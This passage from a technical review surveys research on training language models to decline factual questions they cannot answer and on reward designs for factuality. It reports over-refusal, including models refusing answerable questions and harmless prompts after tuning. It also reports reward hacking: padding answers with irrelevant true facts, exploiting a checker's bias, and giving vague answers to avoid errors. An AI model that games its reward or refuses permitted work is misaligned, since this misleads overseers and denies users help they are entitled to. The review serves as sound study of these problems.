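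GPT-4o compared each model's answers to feasible tasks with those of a reference model. The win rate fell from 35.7 to 33.5 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 44.3 per cent for the larger one. The larger model's refusals of feasible tasks rose only from 7.0 to 8.1 per cent, so most of its loss must have come from worse answers. Some of the tasks are now out of date as examples of infeasible ones, since a current assistant with the right tools can book a flight.

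### Why models decline questions they can answer

The main side effect on factual questions is over-refusal. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite earlier work in which refusal-aware tuning lowered accuracy from 45.1 to 28.6 per cent on TriviaQA and from 24.7 to 15.9 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They attribute over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data.

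The first, which they call static conflict, arises when similar questions get opposite labels. Suppose a model knows little about two minor composers and guesses where each was born. If only one guess is right, the model will be trained to answer that question and decline the other, although it knows equally little about both. The model can't learn a sensible boundary between answering and declining from such pairs, and may start declining similar questions whose answers it knows.

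Dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during training while the labels stay fixed. Fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that the model had but did not use, so it may become able to answer a question that it failed at the start and that is still labeled "I don't know".

To look for this effect, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered well. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, they looked at questions where the model had given the correct option a probability below one half, and found that this probability rose for 69 per cent of them. That figure overstates the problem, because it includes rises too small to change the answer. On TriviaQA, they sampled ten answers to each question and measured the share that were right. That share rose for only 12 to 23 per cent of the questions the model had mostly answered wrongly.

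### Choosing better examples

Zhu, Ma and colleagues' method, CRaFT, removes examples likely to cause either conflict. It begins with the same brief fine-tuning and discards any question that the model failed before but does better on afterward. It then ranks the remaining questions by certainty, which is how consistent the model's answers are, whether right or wrong. CRaFT keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest, which removes lucky guesses such as the composer's birthplace.

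Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, choose examples by their gradients, the directions in which they would push the model's weights. GRAIT selects the "I don't know" examples whose gradients best match the average for unknown questions. It then gives each selected example x a weight that grows with

$$I(x) = g(x)\cdot(\bar g_{\text{unknown}} - \bar g_{\text{known}})$$

where g(x) is the gradient for refusing question x, and the other two terms are the average gradients for refusing unknown and known questions. An example therefore counts for more if it teaches the model to refuse what it doesn't know without also teaching it to refuse what it does.

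The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B, in percentages. The model declined the remaining questions. The researchers trained one version on MMLU questions and another on TriviaQA, and tested the TriviaQA version on Natural Questions as well.

| Method | MMLU, right | MMLU, wrong | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | Natural Questions, right | Natural Questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
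| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| Standard refusal-aware tuning | 63.9 | 21.6 | 56.6 | 28.3 | 25.1 | 74.9 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 57.8 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 57.6 |
| GRAIT | 50.4 | 6.9 | 55.3 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 38.8 |

Although both methods aim to reduce over-refusal, on MMLU they gave fewer right answers than the standard recipe. They made far fewer errors in exchange. Both papers judge this exchange by the Truthful Helpfulness Score, which works out as

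$$\text{THS} = R - \frac{R_0}{W_0}\,W$$

where R and W are the shares of right and wrong answers after training, and R₀ and W₀ are the shares before it. The original model scores zero, and so would a version of it that refused questions at random. On MMLU, the score was 20.4 for the standard recipe, 34.0 for CRaFT and 36.4 for GRAIT.

The size of that lead depends on the penalty for an error. The formula deducts about two points for each wrong answer on MMLU, because the original model was right about twice as often as it was wrong. With a deduction of one point, the three methods nearly tie, at 42.3, 43.7 and 43.5. GRAIT's advantage is clearer on the older Llama-2-7B, where it cut wrong answers on MMLU from 52.8 to 27.1 per cent and right answers only from 45.6 to 43.5 per cent.

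The results on Natural Questions are much worse. All three methods score below zero, so the original model would have done better by refusing at random. After standard tuning, the model answered every question, so refusals can't explain its 15-point drop in accuracy. The model may have forgotten some facts or begun to phrase its answers in ways the marking software did not accept.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that training can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it. They measured how strongly each "I don't know" example pushed the model to refuse unknown questions and known ones, and found a correlation of 0.886 between the two effects. The examples that best taught the model to refuse unknown questions therefore also tended to make it refuse known ones. GRAIT's weighting is designed to counter this, but it had a small effect. Removing it lowered the share of correct answers on MMLU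 from 50.4 to 49.6 per cent.

### Effects on reasoning and other tasks

Training on factual questions can also affect tasks unrelated to recalling facts. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tuned three models with CRaFT, then trained them further to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each model refused. All figures are percentages.

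| Model | Stage | GSM8K | MMLU | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 65.5 | 62.9 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | After CRaFT | 42.3 | 65.5 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | After further safety training | 66.6 | 61.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 62.6 | 69.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After CRaFT | 37.5 | 70.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After further safety training | 70.1 | 70.5 | 18.2 |
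| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 47.6 | 71.2 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | After CRaFT | 45.2 | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | After further safety training | 51.8 | 69.6 | 32.4 |

CRaFT lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores on GSM8K's arithmetic problems by more than 20 points, while their MMLU scores rose slightly. The GSM8K scores recovered after safety training, which is unlikely to have retaught the models arithmetic. This suggests that CRaFT had suppressed the skill without erasing it. The models may have been refusing the problems, or skipping the intermediate steps after training on short answers. The scores are also erratic, since safety training alone lowered Llama's GSM8K score to 50.3, but the same training after CRaFT raised it to 66.6.

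Llama and Qwen also refused many more harmless questions after CRaFT. One likely reason is that models represent refusing from lack of knowledge and refusing for safety in similar ways. Son and colleagues compared activations for prompts that were unsafe or beyond the model's knowledge with activations for matched answerable prompts. The directions linked to the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Training that strengthens one kind of refusal could therefore strengthen the other.

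Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, filter single claims instead of whole questions. Their method, Recall Rewrite, breaks each human-written training answer into claims and has another model write five questions about each one. The base model answers each question twice. A claim stays if the base model's answers support it on at least two questions and contradict it on no more than two. The other model then rewrites the training answer without the claims that failed, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

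The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-4B on 3,468 original examples and another on the rewritten ones, then asked each for 500 biographies. Training on the rewritten data raised the share of claims that sources supported from 36.0 to 56.2 per cent, but the model refused to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 for the other version. The number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell by about 7,000, nearly three for every supported claim lost. On WildHalu, a broader set of 500 subjects, the model lost more supported claims (about 1,900) than unsupported ones (about 1,300).

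General ability barely changed, with the average over four benchmarks falling from 69.8 to 68.9. Becker and colleagues examined the two largest drops. The score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell by 3.2 points because the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. On the other prompts, it did as well as the model trained on the original data. The GSM8K score fell by 2.3 points, but the model refused none of the problems. Its errors looked like ordinary mistakes, and the drop was no larger than the differences between other training methods.

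Another experiment supports the idea that conflicting examples blur the boundary between answering and refusing. Becker and colleagues built three training sets, each with the same 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers. When the ordinary answers contained only factual claims the model knew, it refused to write 214 biographies. It refused 13 when half of those claims were unknown and 4 when all of them were. Examples that require a model to state things it doesn't know seem to undo much of what the refusals teach. The answers also differed in length, but probably not by enough to explain such a large change.

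### Errors that resemble knowledge

Better examples can help only if the model has some internal sign that an answer is wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that many errors lack a clear sign. They call an error an unassociated hallucination when the model has no relevant information. For example, a model with no information about Brenda Johnston may give her birthplace as Portland. In an associated hallucination, the model may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago because it has learned a strong, real link between Obama and that city.

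To tell associated errors from unassociated ones, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. Of 12,293 answers from Llama-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 7,381 were unassociated errors and 1,406 were associated errors.

They then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had got right. It refused 82 per cent of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28 per cent of those that had produced associated errors. It also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly, so the training did not teach it to distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Training directly on associated errors hardly helped, and the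 model still refused only 33 per cent of new ones.

Other signals fail in the same way. The probability the model assigned to its answer separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86, but the AUROC for associated errors was 0.49, no better than guessing. This result follows partly from the sorting method, which defines associated errors by their resemblance to correct answers. But the practical problem remains, especially for well-known subjects. Associated errors made up 14 per cent of all answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, and nearly three in ten of the wrong answers about them.

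### A cost without forgetting

Withholding answers can remove correct ones even when the model forgets nothing. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. A doubt signal flags some of its answers, and the software replaces those with "I don't know". At a moderate setting, the signal flags 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 15 per cent of the right ones. At a strict setting, it flags 95 per cent of the wrong answers and 45 per cent of the right ones.

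| Setting | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, as a share of answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60 |
| Moderate | 510 | 80 | 410 | 86 |
| Strict | 330 | 20 | 650 | 94 |

All three rows use the same model weights, so forced-answer accuracy stays at 60 per cent, but the share of right answers falls by 9 or 27 percentage points.

Stricter settings lose more right answers for each error they prevent. Moving to the moderate setting prevents 320 errors and loses 90 right answers, or about one right answer for every 3.6 errors. Moving from there to the strict setting prevents only 60 more errors and loses another 180 right answers, or three for every error. The second step is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good.

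Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that real models face this kind of trade-off because their uncertainty signals don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. They call this ability discrimination and distinguish it from calibration. A model that assigns 60 per cent confidence to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it can't use that confidence to decide which answers to withhold, because it is the same for all of them.

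In the studies that one paper reviews, signals for separating right from wrong factual answers mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper also simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25 per cent of questions wrong. Cutting that error rate to 5 per cent means discarding 52 per cent of the right answers. The loss is still about 28 per cent at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5 per cent only at 0.95 or more.

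The 5 per cent is a share of all questions, including those declined. The simulated model would answer about 36 per cent of questions correctly, so roughly one in eight of its answers would still be wrong. These figures depend on the confidence distributions the researchers assumed. For evidence from real models, they cite results on SimpleQA Verified, a version of the SimpleQA test, where most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while those with fewer errors declined far more often.

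That evidence dates from 2025, and newer models such as Gemini 4 Carbon have a better balance. But Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience do not show how many right answers it withheld, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim that such a loss is unavoidable.

### Expressing doubt instead of refusing

Yona and colleagues propose that models give answers they are unsure of and say how unsure they are. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable warning would not count as one. In the example above, the moderate setting discards 410 answers, of which 90 are right. If the model gave all 410 and marked them as doubtful, the user would get the 90 right answers along with 320 wrong ones.

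The warning has to reflect the model's own uncertainty about that particular answer. To measure this uncertainty, Yona and colleagues ask the model the same question k times and count how often the new answers contradict the original one, A:

$$\text{confidence}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of contradictory answers}}{k}$$

They compare this with how confident the wording sounds to a reader. If the model contradicts itself in four out of ten attempts, its wording should suggest about 60 per cent confidence. On their scale, wording unrelated to the model's confidence scores 0.5 and a perfect match scores 1. They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

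The results on associated hallucinations are the most serious challenge to this proposal. A model that has firmly linked Obama with Chicago will probably give the same wrong birthplace every time. Its confidence is high by the formula, so it should state the error without warning. Cheang and colleagues found that methods based on consistency also struggled to tell such errors from correct answers. Yona and colleagues accept that some such errors will remain, call them honest mistakes, and say that only better knowledge can remove them.

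This limits the proposal but doesn't defeat it, since most of the errors in Cheang and colleagues' data were unassociated. How much warnings help with those errors depends on what users do with them. A user who ignores every doubtful answer loses the same 90 right answers as before, while one who trusts them all accepts the 320 errors. Warnings help most when a user, or an AI agent with a search tool, can easily check the doubtful answers.

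Dynamic conflict also arises when training a model to give accurate warnings. A fixed set of examples may train the model to sound unsure about something it has since learned to answer, or sure about something it does not know. Yona and colleagues suggest updating the examples as the model changes. Reinforcement learning is another way to address the problem, because it can reward or penalise the answers the model gives at each stage of training.

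## Rewarding language models for factual answers

What a model learns from reinforcement learning depends on how the reward scores errors, omissions and admissions of ignorance. Researchers have tried four main reward designs, and a model can exploit each in a different way.

### Four rewards for the same answers

Suppose a model writes three answers to the question "When and where was Clara Schumann born?" One answer, "Leipzig, 1819", is right. Another, "Leipzig, 1829", has the right city but the wrong year. The remaining answer is "I don't know". The four designs score them as follows:

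- An accuracy reward gives +1 to a right answer and −1 to anything else.
- A claim-share reward gives the share of the answer's claims that sources support, which is 1 for the right answer and 0.5 for the half-wrong one. "I don't know" contains no claims and earns 0.
- An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to any answer without an error and 0 to any answer with one. "I don't know" contains no error, so it earns 1.
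- A three-valued reward gives +1 to a right answer, 0 to "I don't know" and −1 to a wrong answer.

GRPO, the algorithm in most of these studies, converts these rewards into the following advantages.

| Reward | Right | Half wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Claim share | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| All-or-nothing | +0.71 | −1.41 | +0.71 |
| Three-valued | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |

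The designs differ most when the model doesn't know the answer and the group contains only the half-wrong answer and "I don't know". The accuracy reward gives both −1, so training on this group changes nothing, but over many questions the model learns to guess because a guess is sometimes right. The claim-share reward pushes the model towards the half-wrong answer, while the all-or-nothing and three-valued rewards push it towards "I don't know".

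If the group contains only the right answer and "I don't know", the all-or-nothing reward gives both a score of 1. The reward therefore gives the model no reason to state a fact it knows, so something else in the training has to prevent it from declining every question.

### Gaming the share of supported claims

The claim-share reward has the most obvious loophole for long answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that an answer with one correct fact earns the same perfect share as an answer with fifty and is much easier to produce. A model could even answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It correctly called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

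They tried to close these loopholes with a reward that has three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, b$$

F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and b is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to T discourages very short answers, since one supported claim earns 0.5 and fifty earn 0.98. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

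The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of these terms. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

| Reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
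| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Claim share | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Claim share and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Claim share and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The claim-share term alone increased the number of supported claims, so the model did not improve its score by saying less, but it included facts less relevant to the question. Rewarding detail as well made this worse, because the model added more true but general statements. Choosing a model only by accuracy and the number of correct facts would have favored the one trained on both rewards, whose answers GPT-4o rated lowest.

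The relevance term largely solved the problem, though it lowered the share of supported claims by 1.6 points. It also explains much of the advantage over DPO. Training with DPO on pairs chosen for their share of supported claims produced almost the same share, 67.8 per cent, but GPT-4o preferred those answers only 37.8 per cent of the time. On-policy training with the claim-share term raised that preference rate to 43.5 per cent, and adding the relevance term raised it to 54.4. These tests measure helpfulness only on factual questions, not on mathematics or code.

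Other attempts to reward detail have had mixed results. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that avoided errors by giving brief or uninformative answers. When the reward favored answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, the number of claims hardly increased. Rewarding the number of claims relative to the original model's made the answers longer, but accuracy and detail still conflicted.

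*Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which a model can pad its answers with poor material because the reward counts how many checklist points they cover. Its method, FORK, combines checklist coverage and precision in a weighted harmonic mean, much like the combined score for captions. Precision here is the share of content that is both correct and necessary, so the digression on immigration law would lower it. The method needs a good checklist for every training question.

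### Checking the whole answer at once

Chen, Asai and colleagues ran the most complete test of whether a factual reward harms other abilities. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with the all-or-nothing reward, using prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, they searched the web in advance and kept up to ten relevant pages. During training, a program picked the eight passages that best matched the model's new answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the passages contradicted the answer.

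The checker's instructions state that "Omitting information is not a factual error". The checker also passes claims that the passages don't mention, so the model could earn the reward by inventing details too obscure for the stored pages. The evaluation counted unsupported claims as false and still found far fewer of them, which suggests the model did not learn to do this on a large scale.

The researchers compared this reward with DPO, with a claim-share reward, and with a reward from an AI judge that rated general quality from 0 to 10. The table's first results column gives the average share of false claims in biographies and other long answers, and the second gives the share of wrong answers to short questions when the model could say "I don't know". AlpacaEval measures the quality of open-ended answers. The reasoning column averages two mathematics tests and BBH, a varied set of reasoning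 tasks, and the coding column averages HumanEval and MBPP. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | False claims, long answers | Wrong, short answers | AlpacaEval | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 78.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Quality judge | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claim share | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 77.5 | 75.2 |
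| Qwen3-8B | All-or-nothing | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 80.7 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 78.3 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Claim share | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 77.5 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | All-or-nothing | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 77.7 | 74.8 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, the two factual rewards reduced false claims in long answers by similar amounts, but the claim-share reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it by only 0.8. Neither reward had much effect on reasoning or coding. The general quality judge caused the largest losses in mathematics, lowering this model's GSM8K score from 92.8 to 88.1 per cent, and also increased false claims.

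Some of the gains are probably due to chance. The 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning average rose after all-or-nothing training mostly because its BBH score rose by 4.0 points, while the smaller model's BBH score fell by 2.4.

The claim-share model's poor AlpacaEval score doesn't seem to come from lost knowledge. When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy was 19.6 per cent on PopQA and 47.7 per cent on GPQA, compared with 20.2 and 48.2 per cent before training.

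The earlier forced-answer results and claim counts suggest that the larger all-or-nothing model also kept its knowledge, although it withheld a few correct answers when allowed to abstain. The smaller model may have lost a little knowledge, since its forced-answer accuracy stayed at 16.4 per cent on PopQA but fell from 44.2 to 42.6 per cent on GPQA.

### Why the model doesn't decline everything

The all-or-nothing reward alone would let the model answer "I don't know" to every question. The KL penalty discourages this. By the formula that Cho and colleagues used for reasoning training, the best policy weights each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the answer's reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a β of 0.001, this is almost the same as deleting every answer with an error and keeping the others in their original proportions. Suppose the starting model answers a familiar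 question correctly 70 per cent of the time, wrongly 25 per cent, and with "I don't know" 5 per cent. Deleting the wrong answers leaves 93 per cent right and 7 per cent "I don't know". If the proportions on an unfamiliar question are 3, 90 and 7 per cent, the result is 30 per cent right and 70 per cent "I don't know". The model therefore declines mainly on questions it used to get wrong, and nobody has to label which questions it knows.

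Long answers become shorter for the same reason. If each claim has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims is free of errors 59 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an answer with 20 claims. Deleting answers that contain errors therefore removes a much larger share of the long ones.

Real training can depart from this ideal. In one experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a β of 0.001 made the model write short, uninformative answers that rarely contained errors but did worse on AlpacaEval. A β of 0.003 prevented this. The formula predicts almost no flawed answers at either value, so the difference must come from how far the model drifts during training. The successful run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001 and the one on Qwen3-4B used 0.003, so developers may have to tune β for each model.

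Early stopping also affects the results. The researchers ended a run if any ability benchmark fell by more than 10 per cent, then reported results on the same benchmarks. They stopped the claim-share run after 1,000 steps to avoid further damage, while most runs lasted about 2,000. Longer training with the claim-share reward might have reduced hallucination further but done more harm. They can't have applied the rule strictly, because the claim-share model's AlpacaEval score was 23 per cent below the original model's. The all-or-nothing models fell by no more than about 4 per cent on any benchmark.

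It is less clear which feature of the all-or-nothing reward protects the quality of the answers. When the researchers turned the claim share into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5, quality still fell. But that threshold lets nearly half the claims be false, so it is a poor test of whether requiring a perfect answer protects quality. Rewarding the share of claims that no passage contradicted led to true but less relevant statements. When the same checker rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles.

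### A middle value for "I don't know"

The three-valued reward encourages the model to answer when it can probably do so correctly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on questions from CRAG, a test of factual question answering, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. The table gives average results, in percentages, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without relevant documents in the prompt. R-Tuning is a form of refusal-aware tuning.

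| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| Accuracy reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than 60 per cent both with and without documents. Right answers fell by 1.1 points without documents and rose by 6.7 points with them. Without documents, right answers fell further for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 22.7 to 18.6 per cent, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 per cent.

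The accuracy reward produced more right answers than the three-valued reward in every setting, with a gap of 7.8 points for Llama with documents. A model trained on accuracy alone almost never abstains, so some of its extra right answers are lucky guesses. Wei and colleagues did not report accuracy when the models are forced to answer, which would show how often the model trained on the three-valued reward abstains from questions it could answer correctly.

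The reward for abstaining sets how confident the model should be before it answers. If an answer has probability p of being right and "I don't know" earns a, answering pays better when

$$p - (1-p) > a, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1+a}{2}$$

Wei and colleagues tried three values of a. The results below are for Llama on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence threshold (%) | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
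|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 more points and right answers by 6.1 more. Developers can therefore avoid most of the errors while losing few right answers, but they lose many more right answers if they want to remove more errors.

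A poor checker can lead the model to decline almost every question. When a simple rule-based program marked the answers instead of a language model, the trained model gave wrong answers to only 3.6 per cent of questions, but its scores imply that it gave almost no right answers either. This is probably because such a program rejects correct answers in unfamiliar wording. If the program accepts only half of the correct answers, even a model that is always right gets an average reward of zero for answering, so saying "I don't know" is at least as good.

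Giving the model extra guidance about its own knowledge did not help. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, rewarded "I don't know" with +1. On CRAG with documents, this raised the share of wrong answers from 19.4 to 21.9 per cent. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned, the same dynamic conflict that affects refusal-aware tuning.

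Fixed training pairs again worked less well than fresh answers. With documents, DPO on fixed pairs left an average of 51.1 per cent of answers wrong. Replacing the pairs after each round of training reduced this to 31.7 per cent by the third round, but it rose to 42.8 per cent in the fourth.

The only mathematics test was GSM8K, which contains only school-level problems. Training with the three-valued reward raised right answers from 83.0 to 84.6 per cent and reduced wrong ones from 16.3 to 12.7 per cent. R-Tuning reduced right answers to 2.4 per cent because the model declined 91.3 per cent of the problems, even though they were unrelated to the training questions. Fine-tuning on the correct answers to the factual questions reduced right answers to 16.3 per cent without any refusals, probably because it taught the model to answer without working through the problem.

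### Factual rewards for reasoning models

Several methods from 2026 apply factual rewards to a model's written reasoning as well as its answers, and are tested on both hallucination and mathematics. Most of them include mathematics problems in the training data, so a rise in mathematics scores isn't evidence that the factual reward is harmless. The right comparison is with a model trained on the same data without the factual reward.

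Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *FARCA*, training two models with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,500 mathematics problems. KnowRL gives the whole chain of reasoning one factual score, while FSPO and FaithRL score each step. Their own method, FARCA, scores each fact, much as some methods score separate parts of a caption. The results are percentages for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and higher is better on all four tests.

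| Training | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 23.6 | 32.2 | 66.0 |
| Accuracy reward, mathematics only | 18.1 | 10.2 | 54.8 | 77.2 |
| Accuracy reward, all data | 42.6 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| KnowRL | 42.0 | 25.6 | 51.8 | 75.6 |
| FSPO | 35.5 | 23.7 | 36.2 | 72.1 |
| FaithRL | 43.3 | 25.4 | 53.8 | 76.1 |
| FARCA | 45.4 | 26.7 | 63.2 | 84.5 |

Adding factual questions to the mathematics training lowered scores on the two mathematics tests by about 1.5 points and more than doubled both factual scores. KnowRL and FaithRL then made little difference to the mathematics scores. The model trained with FSPO scored 17 points lower on MATH500 than the one trained with the accuracy reward. This was close to the untrained model's score, so the FSPO model seems to have gained little from the mathematics training.

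That result is an outlier. On Llama-3.2-3B, FSPO scored only 0.8 points below the accuracy reward on MATH500. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports differences of 1.2 to 1.4 points for three other models. A point on MATH500 is only five problems, which could be chance for any one model, but FSPO did worse in all five comparisons. It probably lowers mathematical accuracy slightly.

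FARCA first asks a checker how well the evidence supports each fact, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then removes the most relevant sentence from the evidence and asks again. If the score hardly changes, the checker was probably not relying on the evidence, so the fact gets a low reliability weight w. For a fact with score s in an answer with advantage A, the new advantage for the words that state it is

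$$\bar A = (1-w)\,A + w\,s\,|A|$$

Suppose a chain of reasoning ends in a wrong answer and has an advantage of −1, but contains a true fact with a score of 0.9. If the score's weight, w, is 0.8, the words that state the fact get an advantage of 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.52, so training makes them more likely. If w is 0.3, they get −0.43, so training still penalizes them for the wrong answer, but less than it would at −1.

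FARCA improved on the accuracy reward in all eight tests of both models, which is evidence against a necessary trade-off. It is unclear why better credit for facts in 2,000 trivia questions would give it a ten-point lead on MATH500, since Xie, Zheng and colleagues describe the training on mathematics problems as standard GRPO.

Hu and colleagues address errors about facts that the model knows. They examined the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 2,500 problems. In about two-thirds of the faulty cases, the model stated a fact wrongly in its reasoning but got it right when asked separately. Their method, SSC-GRPO, has the model check each step against its other attempts at the same problem and gives more credit to steps that agree with those attempts. After training, the share of problems with this kind of error fell from 22.8 to 16.9 per cent.

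Compared with ordinary GRPO on the same model, SSC-GRPO raised the score on TruthfulQA from 54.5 to 55.3 per cent and on MATH500 from 84.8 to 85.4. These gains are small, and training took about 40 per cent longer. The method also can't correct an error that the model repeats in every attempt, such as a strong false association between a person and a city, because it would treat that error as a consistent step and might reinforce it.

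Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained only on trivia questions in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, which makes it a cleaner test for damage to reasoning. They found that Qwen3-8B answered 7.5 per cent of such questions correctly when it replied directly but wrongly after reasoning. Reasoning corrected another 11.7 per cent. Their method, MARGO, puts six answers with reasoning and two direct answers in each GRPO group. If the direct answers to a question earn a higher average reward than those with reasoning, every answer with reasoning gets a lower advantage than it would in a group containing only answers with reasoning.

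| Model | Factual questions, before | Factual questions, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8 | 25.5 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.6 | 29.6 | 79.2 | 80.7 |

The table gives average accuracy in percentages, always with reasoning. The mathematics tests, AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25, consist of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. Training on facts alone therefore did not measurably harm demanding mathematical reasoning. But Wang and colleagues gave "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so MARGO reduces errors by getting more answers right and does not teach the model to withhold doubtful ones. Among the methods here that encourage abstention, the all-or-nothing reward was tested on the widest range of other abilities, but not on competition mathematics.

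## How reasoning training and hallucination affect each other

Rewarding text models for factual answers mostly did not reduce their math performance. Reasoning training has a larger effect on hallucination. It often makes models more likely to answer questions that have no answer, and some studies report that it also makes vision-language models hallucinate more about images.

### The hallucination tax of reinforcement finetuning

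Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems using reinforcement finetuning, another name for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They then tested the models on unsolvable problems, such as naming the number erased from a run of consecutive integers without knowing where the run starts. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

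After reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 8 per cent of the problems in UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30 per cent. Shi and colleagues report relative drops of more than 80 per cent in some cases, and call the effect a hallucination tax. The models seldom declined even before training.

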